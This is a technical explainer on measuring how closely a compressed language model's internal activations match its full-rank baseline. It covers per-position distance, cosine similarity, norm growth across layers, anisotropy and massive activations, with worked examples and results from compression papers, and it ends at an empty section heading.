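# Comparing the internal activations of a compressed model with its full-rank baseline: distance, cosine similarity and representational similarity

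## What is being compared

Large language models are expensive to run, so engineers often compress them, replacing the original network with a smaller or cheaper version. They usually compare only the outputs of the compressed network and the original, called the baseline. For example, they score both on the same benchmark or on how well they predict the same text. They can also run both networks on the same text and compare, layer by layer, their activations, the intermediate numbers each network computes on the way to its output.

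### Hidden states and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with an ID number in a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all of these models are transformers, and *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a paper on compression, summarizes the calculation they perform. The network uses each token's ID to look up a vector of d numbers in a table called the embedding matrix, so a text of N tokens becomes a matrix with N rows and d columns. That matrix passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which handles each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns each row into a set of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

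A hidden state is the vector that a layer outputs for one token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the hidden states as a residual stream, a running sum of the original embedding and everything that the layers so far have added. Each sub-layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its result back in. An error that compression introduces at layer 3 therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

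Running sums also tend to grow. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found hidden states getting longer with depth, to an extreme degree in two of them (GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B). Normalization layers keep this growth from reaching the sub-layers. In most current designs each sub-layer receives a rescaled copy of the hidden state, while the stream itself keeps its length. There are two common versions, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) gives the formulas for both:

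- LayerNorm: output_i = γ_i · (x_i − μ) / σ + β_i, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the d entries of x.
- RMSNorm: output_i = γ_i · x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d), with no mean subtraction and no β.

The gains γ and offsets β are learned numbers. Before they are applied, normalization gives the vector a length of √d, whatever its original length. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, where d = 4,096, that length is 64. For example, when d = 2, RMSNorm without gains turns the hidden states (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same vector, roughly (0.85, 1.13). So if compression only doubled a hidden state, the next sub-layer would receive the same input as before. The doubled vector would remain in the residual stream, though, and later additions would be smaller relative to it.

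In each network, the hidden states of one layer form an activation matrix with one row per position and one column per feature. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses H_A for the baseline's matrix and H_B for the compressed network's. The embedding output and the layers after it each have their own pair of matrices. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields about 135 million numbers per network, and comparing them requires some kind of summary.

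Row i of H_A and row i of H_B must come from the same token in the same context. Both networks therefore process the same fixed text, a procedure known as teacher forcing, and must split it into the same tokens. If each network continued its own text instead, their contexts would no longer match after the first differing word.

### Rank and the forms of compression

Most of a network's parameters are in its weight matrices. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Counting columns gives the same number. If every row is a multiple of one nonzero row, the rank is 1. A matrix with m rows and n columns has full rank when its rank equals the smaller of m and n.

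Low rank saves space because an m-by-n matrix of rank k can be written as the product of an m-by-k matrix and a k-by-n matrix. Storing these two factors takes k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1,024 the two factors hold half as many, and at rank 2,048 they hold as many as the full matrix.

**Truncating the singular value decomposition (SVD)** is the standard way to get a low-rank matrix from a trained one. The SVD writes W as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a singular value that gives its size. Truncation keeps only the k largest pieces, which gives the closest rank-k matrix to W in the least-squares sense. Strict rank is a crude description of trained weights because it counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4, yet one direction dominates it. Shivagunde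 and colleagues therefore also use measures such as the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, or 1.03 for this matrix.

**Pruning** sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. Magnitude pruning drops the smallest weights. Wanda, a newer method, ranks each weight by its size times the typical size of the input it multiplies, and SparseGPT also adjusts the weights that remain. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) treats all three as disturbances of the activations. If pruning changes W to W + ΔW, then for an input x the output of that matrix shifts by ΔW·x. The damage depends on how ΔW aligns with the inputs the matrix receives, and magnitude pruning does not take those inputs into account. Structured pruning removes entire neurons, attention heads or layers, so the remaining network is smaller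 and can run faster without special software.

**Quantization** stores numbers with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, by rounding them to a coarse grid. Some methods round only the weights. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) explain in *QuaRot* that rounding the activations too is harder because a few features take values far larger than the rest, which widens the spacing of the grid.

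**Distillation** trains a smaller student network to mimic a larger teacher. The student may have a different width and depth, and may or may not start from the teacher's weights.

**Pre-training under a rank constraint** starts from random weights, whereas the other methods shrink a finished network. It limits rank somewhere in the training process, and a separate full-rank run serves as the baseline. CoLA and SLTrain put the limit in the architecture. CoLA replaces each dense matrix with two thin ones and a nonlinear function between them, and SLTrain uses a low-rank product plus a sparse matrix. ReLoRA trains low-rank additions and periodically merges them into the weights. GaLore projects the gradients used to update the weights into a low-rank subspace, and Fira builds on it to recover full-rank updates with the same memory use. GaLore and Fira save memory only during training. They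 produce networks as large as the baseline, so "compressed" describes those networks only loosely.

### Shared coordinates

Subtracting one network's hidden state from another's assumes that feature k plays the same role in both networks. Suppose the baseline's hidden state for some token is (3, 0), and a second network is identical except that its two features are swapped throughout, so its hidden state is (0, 3). The two vectors are orthogonal and about 4.2 apart, but the networks produce the same output for every input.

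Swaps are the simplest case. Ashkboos and colleagues prove in *SliceGPT* that any rotation of the residual stream can leave a transformer's output unchanged. The rotation is represented by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. RMSNorm without gains divides a vector by a multiple of its length, so normalizing xQ gives the same result as normalizing x and then applying Q. If every matrix that adds to the stream is multiplied by Q, and every matrix that takes input from the stream is multiplied by Q's inverse, the two cancel. The gains must first be absorbed into the neighbouring weight matrices, and LayerNorm's mean subtraction can also be absorbed into them. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends this to rectangular matrices, showing that with a suitable Q a wider network can compute the same function.

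If the gains stay where they are, there are fewer ways to change a network's coordinates without changing what it computes. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that for RMSNorm models with generic gains, the only changes left are reordering features and flipping their signs. For example, coordinate 17 in one network can be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes exactly the same thing.

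Whether two networks share coordinates therefore depends mostly on whether they descend from the same weights. Pruning, plain quantization and SVD truncation all edit the baseline's weights in place, so feature k of the stream stays feature k. The best measurements are of a related case, models trained further from a common base. Sweeney matched features by their activations and found that 96.2% kept their slots between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, and 100% between the base model and its instruction-tuned version. Compression should keep at least as many in place, since rounding or deleting a weight is unlikely to move a feature to another slot.

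Hidden states from separate training runs don't appear to match coordinate by coordinate. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have the same width but were pre-trained separately. When Sweeney predicted each coordinate of one model's hidden states from the same coordinate in the other, the R² on held-out text was −0.97. (R² is the share of variance that a prediction explains, and a negative value means the prediction is worse than always guessing the average.) The best reordering of the coordinates, with sign flips, raised it only to −0.72, while a general rotation reached 0.15 and a regularized linear map 0.47. The two models therefore have a good deal in common, but along different axes, so a vector-by-vector comparison would miss it. By default, a network pre-trained under a rank constraint counts as a separate run from its baseline, though the two might keep some coordinates in common if they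 start from the same random weights.

Even a model compressed from the baseline's own weights may represent its hidden states in a different basis. QuaRot rotates the residual stream before rounding, to spread the outlying values over many features. SliceGPT rotates it so that the least important directions fall on their own axes, then deletes those axes. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) keeps this scheme but chooses the directions partly by how sensitive the output is to them. After deletion, H_B has fewer columns than H_A, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Whoever compressed the network knows the rotation and can easily map the hidden states back before comparing them, but a script that only loads the two checkpoints and subtracts skips this step.

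### Fidelity and quality

Fidelity is how closely a compressed model matches its baseline, while quality is how well a model performs, whether or not it matches the baseline. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between "distance" and "capability" metrics, and its results show why the distinction is needed. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but accuracy stayed within about 2% of the baseline's because the changes in the two directions roughly cancelled.

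The most common measure of a language model's quality is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Perplexity doesn't compare the compressed model with the baseline, and differences between the two can cancel in the average. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the baseline might give the correct token a probability of 0.4 at each of two positions, while the compressed model gives it 0.2 at the first and 0.8 at the second. Both models have a perplexity of 2.5, even though their probabilities differ at every position.

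Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence catches the disagreement. With p as the baseline's distribution over the next token and q as the compressed network's, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary and then averaged over positions. It equals zero only when the distributions match everywhere. In the example it comes to 0.24 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

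However, KL figures from different texts don't compare well. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models and counted how often each copy's top token differed from the baseline's. Among pairs of copies that clearly differed on that count, ranking by KL gave the wrong order in 0.2% of cases when the model and text were the same, and in 10.8% when they were not.

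KL also does not measure a model's quality. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both had a KL of 0.10 nats from the baseline and nearly the same share of changed tokens, but magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda pruning raised it by 4.8.

Different measures of quality can also give conflicting results. *LOWRANKARENA* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-ran five SVD-based methods under common conditions. One of them, Basis Sharing, cut the compressed layers of Llama-3.1-8B to 80% of their original parameter count. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell from 71.6% to 56.1%, still far above chance, but perplexity on web text rose sixfold, from 9.1 to 54.4.

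KL and changed answers measure output fidelity, while internal fidelity is how close the hidden states are to the baseline's. Neither implies the other. A rotated network produces the same outputs as the baseline, but its hidden states are very different. Conversely, when Thrash and colleagues disturbed hidden states in Llama 3.2 3B by a fixed amount and varied only the direction, the output KL changed.

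Comparing activations can reveal differences that perplexity misses. Shivagunde and colleagues found that models produced by rank-constrained training can have similar perplexity to the baseline but different internal computation. The comparison can also help show whether interpretability tools trained on the original model can be reused. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break hidden states down into interpretable features, take a lot of compute to train. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) report in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* that autoencoders trained on the original model still work on a pruned copy, with a slight loss.

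Three measures are in common use. Per-position distance is the length of the difference between the two networks' hidden states for the same token, averaged over tokens. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between those two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) uses all positions together to measure, from 0 to 1, how similarly the two activation matrices arrange the inputs relative to one another. Unlike the other two measures, it does not require the two networks to share coordinates.

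## Distance between activations at each position

The most direct way to compare two hidden states is to subtract one from the other and measure the length of the difference. Write a_i for the baseline's hidden state at position i (row i of H_A) and b_i for the compressed network's (row i of H_B). The Euclidean or L2 length of a vector, written ‖·‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Shivagunde and colleagues average this length over all N positions, separately for each layer:

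mean distance = (1/N) · Σ_i ‖a_i − b_i‖

The distance is zero only if every hidden state matches exactly, and it has no upper limit. It reflects any change to the activations, which makes it sensitive but hard to interpret.

### Squared and relative versions

Many papers report a squared relative of this quantity. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries, so ‖H_A − H_B‖_F is the square root of the summed squared distances. Mean squared error (MSE) is that sum divided by N·d, the number of entries. Squaring gives large errors more weight. For example, take four positions and a width of d = 4, and suppose one compressed network is off by the same distance everywhere while another is mostly closer but far off at one position:

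| | Distances 2, 2, 2, 2 | Distances 1, 1, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 2 | 2 |
| Frobenius norm | 4 | 5.3 |
| MSE | 1 | 1.75 |

The three measures also scale differently. The Frobenius norm grows with the length of the text, even if the typical error stays the same. The mean distance doesn't, but it grows with the width of the network. If every feature is off by 0.1, the MSE is 0.01 at any width, while the mean distance is 3.2 for a width of 1,024 and 6.4 for a width of 4,096.

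Relative distance is the distance divided by the length of the baseline's hidden state, ‖a_i − b_i‖ / ‖a_i‖. A value of 0.1 means that the error is a tenth as long as the baseline's hidden state. Replacing the hidden state with zeros gives 1, and replacing it with an equally long vector at right angles gives about 1.41. To get a single figure for a layer, one can average the ratios over positions or divide ‖H_A − H_B‖_F by ‖H_A‖_F. The second method gives more weight to positions with long hidden states.

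### Length error and direction error

Two hidden states can differ in length, in direction or in both. To separate the two, start from the law of cosines, with θ as the angle between a and b:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos θ

Subtracting 2‖a‖‖b‖ from the right-hand side and adding it back gives

‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2‖a‖‖b‖(1 − cos θ).

The term (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² is the length error, which is zero when the norms match. The other term is the direction error, which is zero when the vectors point the same way.

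Suppose the baseline's hidden state has a norm of 20 and the compressed network's hidden state is at a distance of 5 from it, so the relative distance is 0.25. If the direction is unchanged, the compressed network's norm must be 15 or 25, a change of 25%. If the norm is unchanged, then 25 = 2 · 20 · 20 · (1 − cos θ), so cos θ is 0.969 and the hidden state has turned by about 14.4 degrees. The norm and direction can also both change. If the compressed network's norm is 23, the change in norm contributes 9 of the 25 units of squared distance, and a turn of 10.7 degrees contributes the other 16. The distance alone can't distinguish these cases, but together with the two norms it determines the angle.

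The split applies to squared distances. The mean distance takes a square root at each position before averaging, so it doesn't divide neatly into two parts. Averaging the two squared terms separately shows how much of a layer's mismatch comes from length.

The identity also shows that a compressed network can reduce its distance by making its vectors shorter. For a fixed angle θ below 90 degrees, the distance is smallest when ‖b‖ = ‖a‖ cos θ. With a baseline norm of 20 and an angle of 60 degrees, a compressed vector of norm 20 is at a distance of 20, and one of norm 10 is at a distance of 17.3. At 90 degrees or more, the closest vector is zero. A method that minimizes distance will therefore tend to produce outputs that are too short when their direction is wrong.

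### Why raw distances don't compare across layers or models

Raw distances are hard to compare across layers because hidden states tend to get longer with depth. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), the norm keeps rising if the layers' additions point partly along the existing stream. For example, the sum of sixteen vectors of length 1 has length 16 if they all point the same way, and still has length 4 if they are all at right angles to one another.

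The size of the effect varies widely between models. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, measured the hidden state at the last token of each prompt in seven models:

| Model | Mean norm, first layer | Mean norm, last layer | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.7 | 3,015.6 | 192× |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.5 | 670.2 | 90× |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 1,452.6 | 139× |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.7 | 1,887.4 | 113× |
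| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 93.1 | 136× |
| Pythia-12B | 85.8 | 585.1 | 7× |
| Gemma2-2B | 89.9 | 423.9 | 5× |

A distance of 0.35 would be half the length of a typical hidden state in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but only about 0.4% of the length of one in the last layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, a relative error of 10% in every layer would give a raw distance of 1.6 in the first layer and 302 in the last, so the average raw distance over layers would depend almost entirely on the last few.

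The growth varies even within a model family. Gemma2-2B has the smallest increase in the table, but *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the mean norm in a 46-layer Gemma model rises from about 940 to 42,900, with one large drop near the end. Norms also differ between models at matched layers. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), hidden states were 4.8 to 20.1 times longer in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama.

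Gupta and Shenk warn that any unnormalized measure of size inherits this trend. One of their own measures of geometric structure rose toward the output when they computed it on raw activations. After they divided by the mean norm, it peaked in the early layers and fell almost to zero by the end.

The same caution applies to the distances that Shivagunde and colleagues report. In the two rank-constrained networks they show in detail, the distance from the baseline grows in the later layers, then falls after the last block and the final RMSNorm. The networks may be diverging from the baseline, or their hidden states may have larger norms in the later layers, which would increase the distance even at a constant relative error. In the second case, the final normalization would bring the distance back down. Relative distances would help distinguish these explanations.

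Norms also vary between positions within a layer, and in many models the hidden state at the first position has an extremely large norm. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured a first-position norm of about 593 in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B and 265 in Mistral-7B, around 14 times the typical norm at other positions. Each model's input automatically starts with the same special token, and the first position can't take in information from later ones, so its hidden state is identical for every text. The ratio is smaller in some newer models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) gives maximum ratios of 3.4 to 5.7 for five Qwen 3.5 models.

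One such vector can dominate an average. Suppose a 256-token text runs through Llama-3.2-3B and a compressed copy, and the copy's relative error is 10% at the first position and 1% everywhere else. The first position then contributes over a third of the mean distance and nearly 99% of the MSE, even though its vector is the same for every text. Averaging relative distances mostly avoids this problem, and leaving out the first position avoids it completely.

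### Distance as a compression objective

Many compression methods are designed to minimize a distance of this kind, one weight matrix at a time. Engineers run a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the network and record the inputs that each matrix W receives. In this literature the inputs are usually the columns of a matrix X, one per token. The method then looks for a compressed matrix W' that minimizes the layer-wise reconstruction error

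‖WX − W'X‖_F,

which is the square root of the summed squared distances between the outputs of the two matrices. It compares the output of a single matrix, whereas the mean distance above compares whole hidden states.

The squared error equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (W − W') XXᵀ (W − W')ᵀ. It therefore depends on the inputs only through XXᵀ, a matrix that records how large the input features are and how they vary together. According to *SVD-Surgeon* (Safari and Hutter, 2026), the quantization method GPTQ and the pruning method SparseGPT rely on the same matrix.

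A small case shows why the inputs matter. Let W be diagonal with weights 4 and 1, and let its two input features be uncorrelated, with means of zero and variances of 1 and 100. The two outputs have variances of 4² · 1 = 16 and 1² · 100 = 100. Now reduce W to rank 1:

- Plain SVD truncation looks only at the weights, so it keeps the 4 and drops the 1. That loses 100 of the 116 units of output variance.
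- Activation-aware truncation keeps the 1 and drops the 4, losing only 16 units.

The activation-aware matrix is further from W, with a squared weight error of 16 instead of 1, but its outputs are much closer to those of W.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, extend this to correlated inputs. They compute a matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, using a standard procedure called Cholesky decomposition. Substituting SSᵀ into the trace formula gives

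‖(W − W')X‖_F = ‖(W − W')S‖_F,

so the task becomes finding the closest low-rank matrix to WS. Truncating the SVD of WS solves it, and multiplying the result by the inverse of S gives W'. This step is called whitening, because S⁻¹X has uncorrelated features of equal size. The squared error is then exactly the sum of the squared singular values that the method drops. In the small case, S has diagonal entries 1 and 10 (after dividing XXᵀ by the number of tokens), so WS has singular values 4 and 10. The method drops the 4, for a squared error of 16.

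The difference was large when Wang and colleagues removed 20% of the parameters of LLaMA-7B. The original model has a perplexity of 5.68 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Plain truncation raised it to 20,061. ASVD, an earlier method that rescales each input feature by its average size but ignores correlations, reached 11.14, and SVD-LLM reached 7.94. However, the calibration data also came from WikiText-2, and a small distance on one kind of text doesn't guarantee a small one on another. On C4, a collection of web text, SVD-LLM more than doubled the perplexity, from 7.34 to 15.84.

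Wang, Alam and colleagues (2025) found in *SVD-LLM V2* that the Cholesky step can be numerically unstable. The step failed on one of two randomly chosen matrices from LLaMA-3 8B. On the other matrix, with 60% of the parameters removed, the error was 5.98, compared with a theoretical minimum of 3.52. Using two successive SVDs instead reaches the minimum.

### Errors that accumulate across layers

Minimizing the error of each matrix doesn't minimize the error of the network, because compressing the early layers changes the inputs of later layers from X to X'. SVD-LLM partly accounts for this when it removes 40% of the parameters or more, by updating each compressed matrix W' to minimize ‖WX' − W'X'‖_F, where X' is the input the matrix will receive in the compressed model. But the target WX' already contains the errors of earlier layers.

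For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2, and the baseline feeds it 10, so it outputs 20. In the compressed model the input is only 9. Keeping the weight at 2 gives an output of 18, which has a local error of zero but is 2 below the baseline's output. A weight of 2.22 would bring the output back to about 20.

This is the main criticism that Hu, Yang and colleagues make in *SAES-SVD* (2026). They applied SVD-LLM to a Llama model and found that the cosine similarity between the compressed and original outputs fell steadily across the layers, from 0.97 to 0.79, even though SVD-LLM minimizes the error at each layer. If the lengths stayed the same, the relative distance would have risen from 0.24 to 0.65. Their method adds a second term to the objective, the squared distance between W'X' and the baseline's true output WX. Minimizing both terms is equivalent to approximating a weighted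 average of the two targets. When the two terms count equally, the target in the example is 19 and the best weight is 2.11. When they used this method to remove 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters, average accuracy fell by 0.02, compared with more than 0.05 for existing methods.

*LACE-SVD* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to the matrices that write directly to the residual stream, and keeps it only if it brings the layer's output closer to the baseline's. The paper reports a WikiText-2 perplexity of 32.57 with 60% of LLaMA-7B's parameters removed, against 53.74 for SVD-LLM. The improvement may be smaller, since the original SVD-LLM paper gives 42.30 for the same model and compression ratio. LACE-SVD also chooses a different rank for each layer, so the gain doesn't come from the correction alone.

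Choosing ranks requires comparing errors between layers, and even relative errors are a poor guide. In *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026) kept 60% of the parameters in the linear layers of two models and tried several ways of dividing them among the layers. Minimizing the sum of the matrices' relative truncation errors nearly doubled perplexity compared with treating all layers alike. Two corrections reversed this increase. One measures how much an error in each matrix matters by compressing that matrix alone and calculating the KL divergence of the network's output. The other adds a penalty for errors in early layers, because these errors have more layers in which to grow.

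| Method of choosing ranks | Llama 3-8B perplexity | Qwen3-8B perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Same compression everywhere | 33.97 | 18.00 |
| Smallest total relative error | 65.70 | 32.57 |
| With KL calibration | 27.56 | 15.58 |
| With KL calibration and depth penalty | 16.08 | 15.07 |

Dividing by the norm puts errors on a common scale, but a 10% error can still do much more harm in one matrix than in another.

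Safari and Hutter's results show that the smallest distance isn't always best, even within a single matrix. They keep the singular values that SVD-LLM selects but adjust them to reduce the estimated increase in the model's loss. Since SVD-LLM's solution already minimizes the reconstruction error on the calibration data, any such adjustment must move the matrix's outputs further from the originals, yet perplexity improves. For OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, it drops from 53.23 to 23.76 with 60% of the parameters removed. With 20% removed, compression does little damage, and perplexity only drops from 12.05 to 12.00.

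## Cosine similarity at each position

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two hidden states, so it avoids the problem of norms that grow with depth. At position i it is

cos(a_i, b_i) = (a_i · b_i) / (‖a_i‖ ‖b_i‖),

where a_i · b_i is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching features. The value is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Averaging over positions gives one figure per layer:

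mean cosine = (1/N) · Σ_i cos(a_i, b_i)

Multiplying b_i by a positive number multiplies the dot product and ‖b_i‖ by the same amount, so the cosine doesn't change. The mean cosine doesn't change either, even if the number differs between positions. Suppose the baseline's hidden states at two positions are (3, 4) and (4, −3), and the compressed network's are (30, 40) and (0.4, −0.3). The mean cosine is exactly 1, although the compressed network's first vector is ten times as long as the baseline's and its second is a tenth as long.

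Like distance, cosine similarity requires both models to use the same coordinates. If an otherwise equivalent network flips the sign of its first feature, the hidden state (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4), and its cosine similarity with the original falls from 1 to 0.28.

Two unrelated directions usually have a cosine near 0. We can rotate the axes so that a lies along the first one, and the cosine is then the first entry of b after scaling b to length 1. The squares of b's d entries sum to 1, so if b's direction is random, each square averages 1/d. Each entry is also equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for a width of 4,096.

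Real activations lie more along some directions than others, which widens the spread of cosines between unrelated vectors. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the vector that one layer of a Llama model adds to the residual stream at one token with the vector that the adjacent layer adds at a different token. The mean cosine was −0.004 and the standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the value for random directions. Each layer's additions lay mostly within 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions.

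### Cosines and angles

Cosines make small errors hard to compare. For a small angle θ in radians, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so the cosine barely changes near zero. A rotation of 30 degrees is three times as large as one of 10 degrees, but its cosine is only about 12% lower (0.866 versus 0.985).

| Cosine | Angle | Relative distance if the lengths match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.14 |
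| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 1.00 |
| 0 | 90° | 1.41 |

When cosine similarity drops from 1 to 0.99, the angle between the two activation vectors grows by 8.1 degrees, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.50 increases the angle by less than one degree.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports angles for this reason. It studies linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of a hidden state's features. The largest possible change in a probe's score is proportional to the distance the hidden state moves, so a rotation of 30 degrees can change the score about three times as much as a rotation of 10 degrees.

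Angles are most useful when all the cosines are close to 1, as they often are after quantization, because they make the remaining differences easier to see. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-32B and a 4-bit copy on the same inputs. The cosine after the last layer was about 0.98, and the hidden states after the final normalization differed by an average of 12.5 degrees.

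It's better to convert each cosine to an angle before averaging. If half the positions match exactly and the other half are off by 60 degrees, the mean angle is 30 degrees, but the mean cosine is 0.75, which corresponds to about 41 degrees.

Either average can hide badly damaged positions. David and colleagues changed single letters in prompts for three models and compared the hidden states with those from the original prompts. At the token with the typo, the hidden state rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, with almost no change in length. About ten tokens later, the rotation was less than 15% as large. Compression could cause similarly local damage. If one position in a 200-token text has a cosine of 0.6 and the rest have 0.999, the mean is 0.997. Reporting the lowest few percentiles, or the share of positions where the hidden state rotates by more than 30 degrees, would reveal the damage.

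### Anisotropy

A cosine of 0.9 is strong evidence of similarity only if unrelated hidden states have much lower cosines, and in many models they don't. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between the hidden states of randomly chosen words in three early language models. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the hidden states as occupying a narrow cone. Vectors that favour some directions over others are called anisotropic.

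One source of anisotropy is a large component that all hidden states share. Write each hidden state as m + z_i, where m is the mean over positions and z_i is the part specific to position i. If the z_i are unrelated and similar in length, the cosine between two different positions is about

‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖z‖²),

or 0.9 when m is three times as long as z. A compressed network that kept m but scrambled everything specific to each token would also score about 0.9 against its baseline.

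The size of this effect depends on the model. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the average cosine between the last hidden states of different prompts was about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, but about 0.8 in a Pythia model. It also depends on which vectors one compares. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. The model's final states for ten unrelated sentences had a mean cosine of 0.9999, while averages of its token outputs had a mean cosine of 0.453.

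The choice of tokens also affects cosine similarity. David and colleagues found an average angle of 34.6 degrees (a cosine of 0.82) between the hidden states of different prompts in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This cosine is far above the 0.2 for Llama in the other study, probably because they took every hidden state at the special token that ends the user's message.

### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

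Sometimes a few features account for most of the similarity. The cosine is a sum with one term per feature, u_k·v_k / (‖u‖‖v‖), and each term is that feature's contribution. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 2, −1) and (100, −1, −2, 1) have a cosine of 0.999 because the first feature dominates the sum, but without that feature their cosine is −1.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) applied this breakdown to GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. One to five "rogue dimensions" dominated the cosine, especially in the later layers. In two layers of XLNet, a single feature accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. Rogue dimensions also determined which tokens had high cosine similarity to each other. After one feature was removed from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones.

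They then set individual features to zero and measured the KL divergence between the model's new and original predictions. The features that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant features barely changed the predictions.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a related effect in larger models that occurs at only a few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, up to four entries in a hidden-state matrix reach magnitudes in the hundreds or thousands, while the median is about 0.2. These entries occur only in features 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and last until layer 30. Other models have them at different tokens, such as "and" and "of" in Mixtral-8x7B. They probably explain the very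 long vectors that other researchers have measured at the first position.

At such a token, the other features have almost no effect on the cosine. An entry of 2,000 adds 4 million to the squared norm, while 4,095 entries of 0.2 add only 164. If the compressed network keeps the large entry, the cosine stays above 0.999 even if every other entry changes sign. One such token has little effect on the mean cosine, because each position's cosine lies between −1 and 1. In a 256-token text, one position can change the mean cosine by at most 0.008, but it can dominate a mean distance. Features that are large at every token distort the mean cosine more.

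Massive activations are essential to the model, unlike the rogue dimensions in GPT-2's last layers. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, and the perplexity became too large to compute. Setting them to their usual values had almost no effect, which means they carry little information about the text.

Massive activations are still common in recent models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that some values in Gemma-3 exceed the upper limit of 16-bit floating-point numbers, about 65,500, and become infinite. A comparison script that calculates norms in that format can overflow at much smaller values, because the square of any number above 256 is too large. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the onset of massive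 activations to a single channel in the input of one feed-forward block. The block's output has massive activations when that channel's value crosses a threshold, which may be high or low depending on the model. A small compression error in that channel could presumably create or remove a massive activation and drastically change the cosine similarity at that token.

### Corrections and their costs

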